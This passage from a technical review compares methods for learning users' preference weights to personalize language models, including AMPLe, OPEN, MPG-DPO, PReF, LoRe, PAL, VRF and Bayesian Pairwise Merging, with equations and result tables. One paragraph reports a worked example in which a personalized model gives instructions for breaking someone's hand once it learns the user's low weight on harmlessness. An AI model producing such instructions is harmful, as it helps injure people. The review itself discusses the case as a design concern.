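AMPLe's likelihood also ignores how much two outputs differ. P has 0.4 more thoroughness than Q and 0.6 less brevity. If those differences were 0.04 and 0.06 instead, the tipping point would be the same and AMPLe would rate the question just as highly. But a user with a thoroughness weight of 0.7 and a temperature of 0.1 would choose correctly 73% of the time with the larger differences and 52% with the smaller ones.

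Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, had found a similar fault in Sadigh and colleagues' volume removal. They prove that it gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical trajectories, from which the system can learn nothing. It works in practice, they argue, because the search tends to stop at some other, more useful pair. They propose to maximize information gain instead:

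$$H(y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(y \mid x, w)\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is high when the system cannot predict the answer. The second is high when the answer would be unpredictable even if the system knew the user's weights, so subtracting it penalizes hard questions.

They tested both rules on 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour the system learned from those questions.

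Switching AMPLe to information gain would not help unless its likelihood changed too. With a fixed floor, every question has the same assumed chance of a mistake. The second term of information gain is then constant, so AMPLe would still choose the question with the most even split.

### Tests on simulated users

Oh and colleagues tested AMPLe only on simulated users. They gave each user a true weight vector, scored the outputs with the same reward functions that AMPLe uses, and drew the choices from the Bradley–Terry model. The dimensions in the assistant task were harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. One summarization task used faithfulness and two scores labelled only "first" and "second". Another used coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, which GPT-4 scored. In the main tests, AMPLe chose from 1,000 pairs of responses to a single prompt.

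The researchers compared four variants, each combining halving or random questions with the floor or the ordinary logistic update. They mainly measured the distance between the true and estimated weights, but the table shows the percentage of pairs on which the two would give different winners, because that is easier to interpret. The noisy users, whose reliability is 5, picked the worse output in roughly 10% of assistant pairs and 23% of summary pairs.

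| Task and user | Questions | Random, logistic | Halving, logistic | Random, floor | Halving, floor (AMPLe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, no errors | 10 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Assistant, no errors | 20 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| Assistant, noisy | 10 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| Assistant, noisy | 20 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Summary, no errors | 10 | 19.4 | 24.9 | 9.0 | 1.2 |
| Summary, no errors | 20 | 15.7 | 25.6 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
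| Summary, noisy | 10 | 14.1 | 24.3 | 21.8 | 8.7 |
| Summary, noisy | 20 | 13.2 | 25.7 | 11.6 | 5.8 |

AMPLe has the lowest figure in every row, and it needs both of its parts. On summaries, halving with the logistic update did worse than random questions, so well-chosen questions do little to help a biased estimator. When users were noisy, the floor with random questions did badly in the first ten rounds. Noise also slowed AMPLe. After 100 questions, it mispredicted 2.8% of summary pairs for noisy users, compared with 0.2% for users who made no errors.

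None of the four variants estimates the user's reliability. The logistic variants assume a finite value, which is wrong for a user who never errs, and Oh and colleagues found that the accuracy of these variants depended heavily on the value chosen. The tests therefore don't show how AMPLe would compare with a logistic update that used the correct reliability.

With four dimensions, AMPLe found the right weights within 20 questions for users who made no errors, and within 40 for users who erred about 10% of the time. It did worse when each question used a different prompt, as would happen in ordinary use, but it still beat the other variants. It was also the most accurate when the researchers varied the true weights across the simplex.

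More accurate weights led to better responses. After ten questions, the simulated users preferred AMPLe's responses to those from the other variants in 76% to 84% of comparisons. In one worked example, the distance between AMPLe's estimate and the true weights fell from 0.38 after five questions to 0.09 after ten and 0.01 after twenty.

The user in that example asked for a way to break someone's hand, and their true weight on harmlessness was only 0.2. The model declined and suggested seeking help after five questions, when the estimate was still poor, but gave instructions after twenty, when the estimate was nearly perfect. A developer who lets users set the weight on harmlessness through their choices may want to put a lower limit on it.

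The simulation makes AMPLe's task easier by using the same reward functions to generate the user's answers and to interpret them, so the user never cares about a quality that the system doesn't measure.

### Real readers and features from a language model

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) had already tried a related method on people. Its system, OPEN, recommends news articles. GPT-4, rather than a developer, lists ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. The prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero, and it is wider for features that GPT-4 ranks higher. Weights can therefore be negative, for example when a reader dislikes celebrity news.

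OPEN then selects the question with the highest expected information gain. Each option combines two of the ten features, and GPT-4 turns the options into a readable question with invented example articles. After each answer, OPEN reweights a collection of possible weight vectors by how well each one predicted the answer.

Roughly 40 people per condition answered questions for five minutes and then chose between real New York Times articles in 15 pairs. Handa and colleagues measured how much, and how early, predictions of these choices improved. OPEN did best. Predictions improved less when GPT-4 wrote the pairwise questions without the information-gain calculation, or when it replaced the Bayesian model as predictor. People who had to interpret the bare feature lists gave much less useful answers, and one said they were "thoroughly confused". The learned weights also predicted choices better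 than participants' own rankings of the ten features, which fits earlier evidence that people are poor at stating their weights.

Oh and colleagues object that OPEN's questions are coarse because they treat each feature as either present or absent. AMPLe's scores are graded, so it can learn how much thoroughness a user would give up for a little more brevity. However, OPEN has evidence from real readers, though only for news and with a list of features that stays fixed during the conversation.

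### Comparisons between outputs already known to be inferior

In *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that AMPLe's questions may include responses that are already inferior to another candidate. The halving rule considers only the two outputs in a pair, not the rest of the pool.

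This matters less if the only aim is to learn weights, because a choice between two inferior outputs can be as informative as any other. Only the difference between their scores counts. But Zhang and colleagues also use each choice to train the model through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen output more likely and the rejected one less likely. For that training, a user's time is better used comparing outputs that might be the best.

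Their method, MPG-DPO, records the trade-offs the user has accepted. Each choice gives a direction, which is the chosen output's scores minus the rejected output's scores. The preference cone is the set of all sums of these directions with non-negative multipliers. One output dominates another if its scores minus the other's lie in the cone, which means that every weight vector consistent with the recorded choices favours the first output.

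The user from earlier who chose P over Q and then S over R has a thoroughness weight between 0.6 and 0.75. Suppose two new outputs score (0.9, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.7). A Pareto comparison would keep both, because neither is better on both dimensions. But the first wins by 0.04 at a weight of 0.6 and by 0.10 at 0.75, so it wins everywhere in between, and MPG-DPO can drop the second without asking the user. In practice, MPG-DPO predicts the scores from earlier ones and drops an output only if the prediction is confident enough. From the remaining outputs, it picks a pair where some of the possible weights strongly favour one output and others strongly favour the other. It ranks pairs by the smaller of these two margins, which favours clear trade-offs over near-ties.

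MPG-DPO has less protection against mistakes than AMPLe. It rejects a new answer only if every remaining weight vector contradicts it by more than a set margin. On the questions it prioritizes, some of those vectors fit whichever answer the user gives, so a mistaken answer passes the check and can exclude the true weights, much as in halving without a floor. Zhang and colleagues prove that comparisons involving dominated outputs become a vanishing share of the total, but only relative to the cone the system has learned, which need not match the user's real preferences.

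In the experiments, an AI judge, Kimi-K3, stood in for the user, and another model scored five dimensions, including correctness and conciseness. Zhang and colleagues did not test AMPLe itself. The closest method they tested fits a Bradley–Terry model to the five scores and selects the pair that would reveal most about the weights. MPG-DPO beat this method by 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points on three win-rate benchmarks, with two 7-billion-parameter models. The gains are small but consistently larger than the variation between training runs.

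Both parts of the method seem necessary. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, the full method had a win rate of 60.7%. This fell to 58.9% without removing dominated outputs and to 59.0% when choosing randomly among the remaining outputs, about the same as ordinary DPO on fresh outputs. Training used one comparison per update over three passes through a set of prompts, after a warm-up on earlier choices. The results therefore apply to training a model for a steady source of judgments, and provide little evidence of how well a preference cone would work for a new user who answers twenty questions.

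## PReF, which first learns the reward dimensions from other users

AMPLe and MPG-DPO can only weigh reward dimensions that a developer has named in advance. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) introduce PReF, which learns the dimensions from other users' choices instead. It first finds a few base rewards that account for the disagreements among many users. For a new user, it estimates only how much each base reward counts, which takes 10 to 20 questions.

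The reward of user $i$ for an output $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_i^j\, \phi^j(x,y),$$

where $\phi^j$ is the score on base reward $j$ and $\lambda_i^j$ is the user's coefficient for it. Unlike ordinary trade-off weights, these coefficients can be negative and don't have to sum to 1. Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a temperature of 1, and the size of the coefficients takes over the temperature's role, so a user who chooses consistently gets larger ones. PReF therefore avoids the failure behind AMPLe's Theorem 4.1, in which weights with a fixed sum had to absorb a wrongly guessed reliability.

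### Factorizing a table of choices

Suppose four users judge the same four pairs of outputs. Each entry below is the log-odds that the user picks the first output of the pair. An entry of 2 means a probability of 88%, 1 means 73%, 0 means 50%, −1 means 27% and −2 means 12%.

| User | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Cara | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
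| Dan | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

Two base rewards are enough to reproduce all sixteen entries. Each user gets one coefficient per base reward, and each pair gets one number per base reward for how far its first output beats its second. The next table gives two sets of values that work.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Ben | (0, 2) | (1, −1) |
| Cara | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
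| Dan | (−1, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Pair 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Pair 2 | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Pair 3 | (1, −1) | (0, 2) |
| Pair 4 | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |

In version A, Dan's entry for pair 3 is −1 × 1 + 1 × (−1), or −2. If Dan had never judged pair 4, his answers to the other pairs would still determine his coefficients, which would predict the missing entry.

Real data contain only single choices, recorded as 1 or 0, rather than log-odds. PReF first uses singular value decomposition to approximate the table of these choices with a few factors. This gives rough coefficients for the users and rough scores for the pairs. A neural network then learns to produce the pair scores from the text, so it can also score new outputs. Finally, PReF adjusts the network and the coefficients together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients.

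The coefficients and the base rewards multiply each other, which gives the fit many local optima, so the starting point matters. Shenfeld and colleagues trained ten models from different random seeds, and the results varied much more when training started from random values, especially for new users. Removing the penalty also made training less stable.

The decomposition also needs several users to judge the same pairs, and most public datasets lack this overlap. PRISM, for example, records the preferences of about 1,500 people from 75 countries in conversations with chatbots. Shenfeld and colleagues used its prompts and participant profiles but had GPT-4o play the participants and make new choices.

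### Why a coefficient is not a priority

Version B fits the table exactly as well as version A. Its base rewards are the sum and the difference of version A's, and the users' coefficients change to compensate. In version A, Ana cares only about the first base reward and Cara cares equally about both. In version B, Cara cares only about the first and Ana cares equally about both. The two versions predict the same choices for every pair, so no further answers from Ana or Cara could show which is right.

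The same holds for any number of base rewards. If $\Lambda$ holds the users' coefficients and $\Phi$ the pair scores, then for any invertible matrix $R$,

$$\Lambda^{\top}\Phi = (\Lambda^{\top}R^{-1})(R\,\Phi).$$

The penalty on the coefficients limits their size but leaves much of this freedom. Rotating the axes doesn't change the length of any user's coefficient vector, so the penalty is the same for every rotation.

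A settings page that displayed PReF's coefficients as a user's priorities would therefore be misleading. Coefficients from two training runs are not comparable either, so a developer who retrains the base rewards has to fit every user again. The user's complete reward function does remain fixed, and it determines the predicted choice between any two outputs. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane et al., 2026) uses a similar factorization and interprets only quantities that stay the same under every choice of $R$.

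Shenfeld and colleagues tried to name what their model had learned. They took the principal components of the base scores, which are the directions in which the responses vary most, and asked GPT-4 to label each one from the responses at its two ends. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to the traits of the simulated users. Principal components rotate along with the base rewards, so these labels are more stable than labels for the raw coefficients, but they still depend on the scale of each base reward and on which responses are in the dataset.

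### Fitting a new user

With the base rewards fixed, fitting a new user is ordinary logistic regression. Write $\Delta_s$ for the base scores of the chosen output minus those of the rejected one in answer $s$. After $t$ answers, the estimate $\lambda_t$ is the vector that maximizes

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \log \sigma(\lambda \cdot \Delta_s) - \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert\lambda\rVert^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. There is only one maximum, so the instabilities of the first stage don't return. The penalty acts like a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, similar to the one in OPEN. A vector of zeros represents a user who picks at random, so a new user starts from indifference rather than from the average taste of earlier users.

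PReF then selects the pair for which its prediction could be most wrong. It measures what the answers have covered so far with the matrix

$$H_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \sigma'(\lambda_t\cdot\Delta_s)\,\Delta_s\Delta_s^{\top} + \beta I,$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function and $I$ is the identity matrix. The plausible coefficients form an ellipsoid around the estimate, called a confidence set:

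$$\sqrt{(\lambda-\lambda_t)^{\top}H_t\,(\lambda-\lambda_t)} \le \zeta_t.$$

The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that earlier questions covered and long in the others. For a candidate pair with score difference $\Delta$, the largest possible error in the predicted reward difference is

$$U_t = \zeta_t \sqrt{\Delta^{\top} H_t^{-1} \Delta}.$$

Suppose a new user has judged three pairs like pair 1 in version A, picking the first output twice and the second once. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the square root is 1.13 for another such pair and 3.16 for one like pair 2. PReF would choose the pair like pair 2, because the user's answers so far give no information about that direction. When the system can generate outputs to specification, it aims for two whose difference lies along the longest axis of the ellipsoid. The square root also grows with the size of the score differences, so, unlike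 AMPLe's rule, it favours pairs with large differences.

The guarantee behind the ellipsoid is weak. The tightest known confidence set for logistic regression has a radius proportional to the number of coefficients, $d$, and to the logarithm of the number of answers. However, its version of $H_t$ changes with every candidate $\lambda$, which makes the search impractical. Shenfeld and colleagues evaluate the matrix only at the current estimate, which loosens the bound by a factor of $e^d$, or about 3,000 with eight base rewards. The factor in their appendix is even larger because its exponent also contains the logarithm of the number of answers.

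They reply that the factor doesn't explicitly affect which question comes next, that the method works well in experiments, and that a finer analysis might give a tighter bound. The first point is correct, since $\zeta_t$ multiplies every candidate's uncertainty by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. But a set this wide doesn't help a system decide when to stop asking or how far to trust the estimate. For that, it needs something closer to the posterior that Bayesian Pairwise Merging carries into a merged model.

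### Results with simulated users

For the Attributes dataset, Shenfeld and colleagues defined seven attributes with two opposite traits each, such as verbose or concise and formal or informal. Each simulated user prefers two traits from different attributes, which gives 84 users. GPT-4o played each user and judged the same 100 pairs of responses in both orders, to cancel any bias towards the response shown first. For PRISM, GPT-4o gave the preferences of 50 simulated users on each of 2,262 pairs, about 3% of all possible user-pair combinations. The tests used new users and new prompts.

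The two main baselines were a standard reward model trained on everyone's choices together and a separate reward model for each user. PReF did better than the standard model from five answers onwards. With fewer than ten answers, it was 10% to 15% better at predicting which response a user would prefer. Its responses also had a higher win rate against non-personalized ones, by about 10% on PRISM and more than 25% on Attributes. A separate model for each user needed more than 500 comparisons to reach its full performance.

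Fifteen selected questions gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones. The number of base rewards also matters because each one adds a coefficient to estimate. On PRISM, with 40 answers per user, using more than six brought little improvement.

Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with two other personalization methods on Attributes. Variational Preference Learning (VPL) encodes a user's answers as a hidden vector and feeds it to the reward model. VPL scored 78% after 5 answers and 80% after both 10 and 20, while PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85%. PAL, described below, scored 61% after 20 answers.

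On PRISM, responses generated with the instructions participants had written for their own chatbots beat non-personalized ones 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for PReF after five answers and 80.2% after ten. This suggests that a few comparisons can personalize responses better than a written description, but a language model playing the participant judged the responses. It had also produced the choices PReF learned from, so any quirks in its role-play would help PReF.

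### Twenty-eight volunteers

The test with people used the base rewards from Attributes, which came from simulated users, so only the coefficients came from humans. Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, although their chart of individual results shows 25. Each person saw 30 prompts with two answers each. PReF selected the first 15 questions and fitted the coefficients to the person's choices. The other 15 prompts were random, and participants compared a default GPT-4o answer with a personalized one. They didn't know about the switch, and declining to choose counted as a tie.

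The researchers could not fine-tune GPT-4o, so they generated many rewrites of the default answer, each with a random combination of traits. The rewrite that scored highest under the participant's coefficients became the personalized answer. Participants preferred it 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Some chose it almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that seven attributes may not include anything the indifferent participants cared about.

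The study doesn't isolate the effect of personalization, because it always compared a first draft with a selected rewrite. Some of the preference may be for rewritten answers in general, or for traits that nearly everyone in this group likes. A comparison with a rewrite selected for another participant, like the control in the home-robot study, would have separated these effects.

### LoRe, PAL and variational reward factorization

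Three related methods also learn from a population first and fit only a small part to each new user.

Like PReF, *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses one set of base rewards for all users, but it requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. It learns a linear map from an existing reward model's internal representation of a response to the base rewards. It doesn't start by decomposing the choice table, so users need not have judged the same pairs. For a new user, LoRe returns the single weight vector that makes their choices most probable.

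Restricting the weights to the simplex is a drawback when people disagree about whether a quality is good. With one base reward and non-negative weights, a user who likes long answers and a user who dislikes them must get the same ranking. In a simulation with such conflicts, Eldagla and colleagues measured 51% accuracy for LoRe with one base reward, against 89% for their own method, which allows negative weights. LoRe needed a second base reward, pointing the opposite way, to reach comparable accuracy. The simplex also doesn't make the weights easy to interpret as priorities, because the base rewards are its corners, and any other set of corners whose mixtures include all the users fits just as well.

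*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same map of outputs and the same $K$ prototype users for everyone. In one version, each prototype is an ideal point on the map, a new user's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes, and outputs closer to it score higher. In the other version, the ideal also depends on the prompt. Bose and colleagues note that this second version is a special case of LoRe's formula. For a simplified PAL, Chen and colleagues prove that the number of answers a new user must give grows with $K$ rather than with the much larger dimension of the representation. They acknowledge that PAL cannot represent a user who lies outside the region spanned by the prototypes.

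PAL reached 91.6% accuracy for new users on a summarization dataset after ten answers from each. But the task was unusually easy because every user in that version of the dataset simply preferred either longer or shorter summaries.

Neither method keeps a measure of uncertainty. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) try to add one in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. In their method, VRF, a network converts each of the user's choices into a bell-shaped distribution over a shared space of tastes. VRF multiplies these distributions together, so the more certain ones count for more and the result narrows as choices accumulate. Each base reward also has a distribution in this space, and the closer it is to the user's, the larger the user's weight on that reward. Computing the weights takes one pass through the network and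 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for the methods that fit each user by gradient descent.

| Method | Shared between users | Fitted to a new user | New user's answers in tests | Uncertainty kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | Base rewards | Coefficients of either sign | 5 to 40; 15 in the human study | Confidence set, used to choose questions |
| LoRe | Base rewards | Weights on the simplex | About 4, 9 or 50 | None |
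| PAL | Map of outputs and prototypes | Weights on the simplex | 2 to 20; 40 in simulation | None |
| VRF | Base rewards and their distributions | Taste distribution, converted to weights | 1 to 9; 50 on one dataset | Spread of the user's distribution |

VRF uses only part of its uncertainty when it predicts a choice. It moves the probability towards 50% if the weighted base rewards disagree about the pair, but the correction is the same whether a user is known to value two qualities equally or almost nothing is known about them. Even so, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies on PRISM was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for a single shared reward model. VRF showed no improvement on one version of the summarization data.

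### Tests against a single shared reward

These methods look weaker in later comparisons. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe reached 71.0% accuracy on PRISM for new users with about four answers each, ten points above a single reward model shared by all users. Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce LoRe's published accuracies, and its developers told them that a bug in the released data preparation had affected those figures. When Lee, Kweon and colleagues tested LoRe on new PRISM users, it scored 59.7%, slightly below the single model's 60.2%, while their own method reached 61.6%.

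PReF had a different problem in those tests, a drop in accuracy for new users. On PersonalLLM, a dataset whose simulated users weight ten existing reward models differently, it predicted 94.4% of choices for users in the training data but only 81.1% for new users with nine answers each. The single model predicted 90.5% for new users. PReF may have done worse partly because it has to estimate every coefficient from those nine answers, and its starting point doesn't pull the estimates towards the average taste. There was also little overlap between users, with about five users per prompt.

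Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on PRISM in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. A single model reached 77.9% accuracy, ahead of PReF (74.3%), PAL (70.7%) and LoRe (66.0%), though LoRe and PAL beat it on summaries with simple differences in style. They also tested whether a more accurate reward leads to better text, using researchers' own paper titles as the correct answers, and found that it hardly did. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, putting examples of the user's past choices in the prompt worked better than any personal reward. However, they used the rewards to steer each word as the model wrote, which is harder than selecting among finished answers, as PReF did in its human study.

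Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the individual part of the reward improves accuracy. They split each user's weights into a population average and a personal deviation, then set the deviations to zero. They used 200 users from Community Alignment, a multi-country preference dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons per user. Accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. For new users, weights fitted to 5 to 50 answers were never more accurate than the population average, and with five answers they were 1.2 points less accurate. The method does find personal tastes when they are strong. After the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

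Real users in these datasets may therefore differ less than the methods assume, or differ in ways that the reward model's representation doesn't capture. The kind of answers being compared probably matters too. The volunteers in PReF's study compared answers rewritten to be noticeably more formal, shorter or funnier, whereas the answers in PRISM come from ordinary chatbots and often differ in quality, which most people judge similarly.

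## Bayesian Pairwise Merging, which turns uncertain weights into a merged model

PReF and its relatives learn from other users' choices, and most of them don't measure uncertainty about a new user. In September 2026, Shen and colleagues presented Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM), which needs only the choices of the user it serves. BPM returns to reward dimensions that developers name in advance, infers a posterior over the user's weights, and merges specialist models in proportion to the posterior mean.

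### From choices to merging proportions

Each specialist in BPM is an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a shared, frozen model. The user compares pairs of outputs, and BPM receives only the choices and the scores.

For each pair, BPM standardizes the scores, subtracts those of the rejected output from those of the chosen one, and divides by the largest difference:

$$d = \frac{\tilde r(\text{chosen}) - \tilde r(\text{rejected})}{\max_t \left|\tilde r_t(\text{chosen}) - \tilde r_t(\text{rejected})\right|},$$

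where $\tilde r$ holds the standardized scores. This keeps the direction of the trade-off and drops its size. Suppose that P, after standardizing, has 0.4 more thoroughness than Q and 0.6 less brevity. A user who picks P gives BPM the vector (0.67, −1), and differences of 0.04 and 0.06 would give the same one. Like AMPLe, BPM therefore assumes that mistakes are as common on close pairs as on clear ones.

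The posterior covers the weights and the temperature together:

$$p(w, \tau \mid \text{choices}) \;\propto\; p(w)\,p(\tau) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\!\left(\frac{w \cdot d_i}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The prior on the weights is a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over the simplex with one parameter. At 1, it makes all weight vectors equally likely, and smaller values favour vectors in which a few dimensions hold most of the weight. Shen and colleagues set it to about 0.20 for radiology summaries, 0.25 for image captions and 0.99 for stories. They based these values on how the scores vary together, before looking at any user's choices.

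The prior on the temperature has a median of 2, which corresponds to a user whose choices are very noisy. At that temperature, the user has at most a 62% chance of choosing the better output, even when the gap between the two outputs is as large as possible.

The posterior has no simple formula, so BPM draws 8,000 samples of weights and temperature from it and uses the average weights as the merging proportions. A user who has answered nothing gets an equal merge of all the specialists.

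### Directions that the comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons are informative only about directions in which the outputs differ, because the likelihood contains the weights only through the products $w \cdot d_i$.

Suppose the chat assistant has a third dimension, friendliness, and every comparison is between a thorough output and a brief one that are equally friendly. Each difference vector is then (1, −1, 0) or its reverse, so the choices depend only on the gap between the first two weights. The weight vectors (0.7, 0.3, 0), (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.4, 0, 0.6) all have a gap of 0.4, so they predict the same choices, although a user with the last vector cares mostly about friendliness. A gap of 0.4 means the friendliness weight can be at most 0.6, but within that limit its estimate depends entirely on the prior.

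These comparisons can't separate the weights from the temperature either. A gap of 0.4 at a temperature of 0.2 predicts the same choices as a gap of 0.2 at a temperature of 0.1. To determine both, the comparisons have to cover as many independent directions as there are dimensions. The radiology rewards need 29 directions, one more than the weights alone would need.

In practice, near-duplicates are probably a bigger problem than dimensions that never vary. The radiology rewards include four versions of BLEU and three of ROUGE, all of which measure word overlap with a reference summary and tend to rise and fall together. A hundred choices may reveal how much a user values overlap, but very little about how to divide that weight among the seven metrics. The division hardly affects predictions of the user's choices, but it can affect the merged model, because each metric has its own specialist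 and the seven specialists may behave differently.

### The user's weights and the best merging proportions

BPM makes two assumptions, and either can fail without the other. The first is that the user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of the scores. If they do, and the comparisons cover every direction, the estimate approaches the true weights as answers accumulate. The second is that merging the specialists in proportion to those weights gives the merged model with the highest weighted score. The comparisons provide no evidence for this, because it concerns how the specialists combine.

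The second assumption comes from a shortcut, which is to use the user's weights directly as the merging proportions. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the merging method that BPM uses. The paper shows that if the merged models cover the whole Pareto front, every user with linear weights has an optimal set of proportions, but it doesn't show that these proportions equal the weights. Another practical option is to test several sets of proportions on sample prompts. In the paper's image-captioning experiment with two rewards, both options came close to the best result.

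They also work out when the shortcut fails. Suppose each reward falls off with the squared distance from its specialist's parameters, at a rate $\eta_i$. The best proportions are then

$$\lambda_i \propto w_i\,\eta_i.$$

If a reward drops steeply as the merged model moves away from that reward's specialist model, the specialist needs a larger share of the merge than the user's weight on the reward. The user's weights are the right merging proportions only if all the rewards drop at the same rate.

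Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters:

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2.$$

The specialists sit at (1, 1) and (3, −1). For a user with equal weights, an equal merge gives (2, 0), with a weighted score of −3.5. The optimum is (2, −0.6), which scores −2.6. In the $x$ direction both rewards fall at the same rate, so equal shares are right. In the $y$ direction the second reward falls four times as fast, so its specialist should get 80%. A merge must use the same shares in both directions, and the best compromise gives the second specialist 71%, which scores −2.86. This recovers about 70% of the equal merge's shortfall from the optimum, and no merge of these two specialists can recover the rest. To address this, Xie and colleagues train each specialist on a mixture of the rewards, which brings the equal merge to about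 (2, −0.58).

Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, measured the gap in language models. For each prompt, they tried many sets of proportions and kept the one with the highest weighted score. This raised the score by up to 13.1%, 19.3% and 24.7% on three tasks, compared with using the user's weights. These figures are upper limits, because no real system knows the best proportions for a prompt in advance. Much of the gain also comes from choosing new proportions for each prompt. Even for users who put all their weight on one objective, for whom the matching specialist should be ideal, the gain was 1.5% to 19.0%.

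### Tests with simulated personas

Shen and colleagues trained 29 specialists for summarizing radiology reports, 21 for captioning photographs and 16 for writing stories. The story rewards include length, coherence and quality of dialogue. Language models simulated the users, with six or seven personas per task. One persona is a ward clinician who minds omissions more than length, and another is an emergency doctor who wants the urgent conclusion first and little else.

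The specialists, their equal merge and 20 random merges answered 250 prompts, giving 1,000 pairs per task. Each persona judged every pair in both orders, and BPM received only choices that stayed the same when the order changed. The 100 comparisons in the main test are therefore less noisy than 100 answers from a person, and each took at least two judgments. The same language model later judged the results on new prompts.

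The table shows the percentage of decided cases in which the persona preferred BPM's output. Decided cases exclude ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the outputs. A figure below 50 means BPM lost.

| Compared with | Summaries, 100 | Summaries, 500 | Captions, 100 | Captions, 500 | Stories, 100 | Stories, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal merge | 91.7 | 88.4 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 64.3 | 76.1 |
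| Shared model without specialists | 76.8 | 76.7 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 81.4 |
| Merge by penalized regression | 74.9 | 84.1 | 72.1 | 75.3 | 57.3 | 71.5 |
| Merge by maximum likelihood | 28.4 | 43.9 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 43.4 | 46.3 |
| Merge by most probable weights | 28.9 | 51.1 | 57.9 | 58.8 | 49.5 | 51.9 |
| Adapted Spectral Souping | 24.3 | 50.2 | 15.6 | 19.2 | 33.2 | 33.7 |
| Best of eight outputs | 82.5 | 85.1 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 67.1 |
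| Weights from the persona's description | 59.6 | 81.9 | 72.0 | 76.2 | 58.9 | 72.4 |
| Inferred principles, equal merge | 74.4 | 88.6 | 48.2 | 59.5 | 44.0 | 52.6 |
| Inferred principles, shared model | 63.9 | 73.2 | 50.2 | 60.3 | 52.0 | 61.0 |
| DPO on the persona's choices | 37.9 | 57.6 | 7.9 | 16.0 | 36.1 | 49.0 |

BPM clearly beat the equal merge on all three tasks, though its win rate among decided cases exaggerates its lead. After 100 comparisons, that rate was 91.7%, 77.1% and 64.3% on the three tasks. Counting ties and order-dependent verdicts as half a win lowers it to 76.5%, 71.9% and 58.6%.

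BPM also beat weights that a language model inferred from the persona's description, as in Promptable Behaviors. This was a fairly demanding test because the language model had the same description that guided the judge, while BPM had only the judge's choices.

BPM did less well against other methods that use the same choices. For the two rows on inferred principles, a language model wrote principles that explained the choices, and the researchers put them in the prompt. After 100 comparisons, BPM was at best about even with this method on captions and stories. DPO, which trains a separate model on each persona's pairs, beat BPM on all three tasks after 100 comparisons, winning 92% of decided cases on captions. However, DPO requires a training run for every user, which BPM is meant to avoid.

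Switching the judge to GPT-5 mini changed the results against the equal merge little. After 500 comparisons, BPM's win rate over the equal merge was 92.8% instead of 90.4% on summaries, and 74.7% instead of 79.8% on captions. But its win rate against DPO on summaries rose from 55.4% to 83.3% with the new judge, so the size of some results depends heavily on the judge.

There is good evidence that the merged models fit particular personas rather than being better for everyone. In six pairs of personas, two pairs per task, each persona preferred the model fitted to its own choices, though rewording the personas' descriptions removed this pattern in one pair. Length does not explain the clearest case, since among stories of similar length, the model fitted to a children's librarian won 54 of 55 decided comparisons when the librarian judged and 5 of 49 when a literary editor did.

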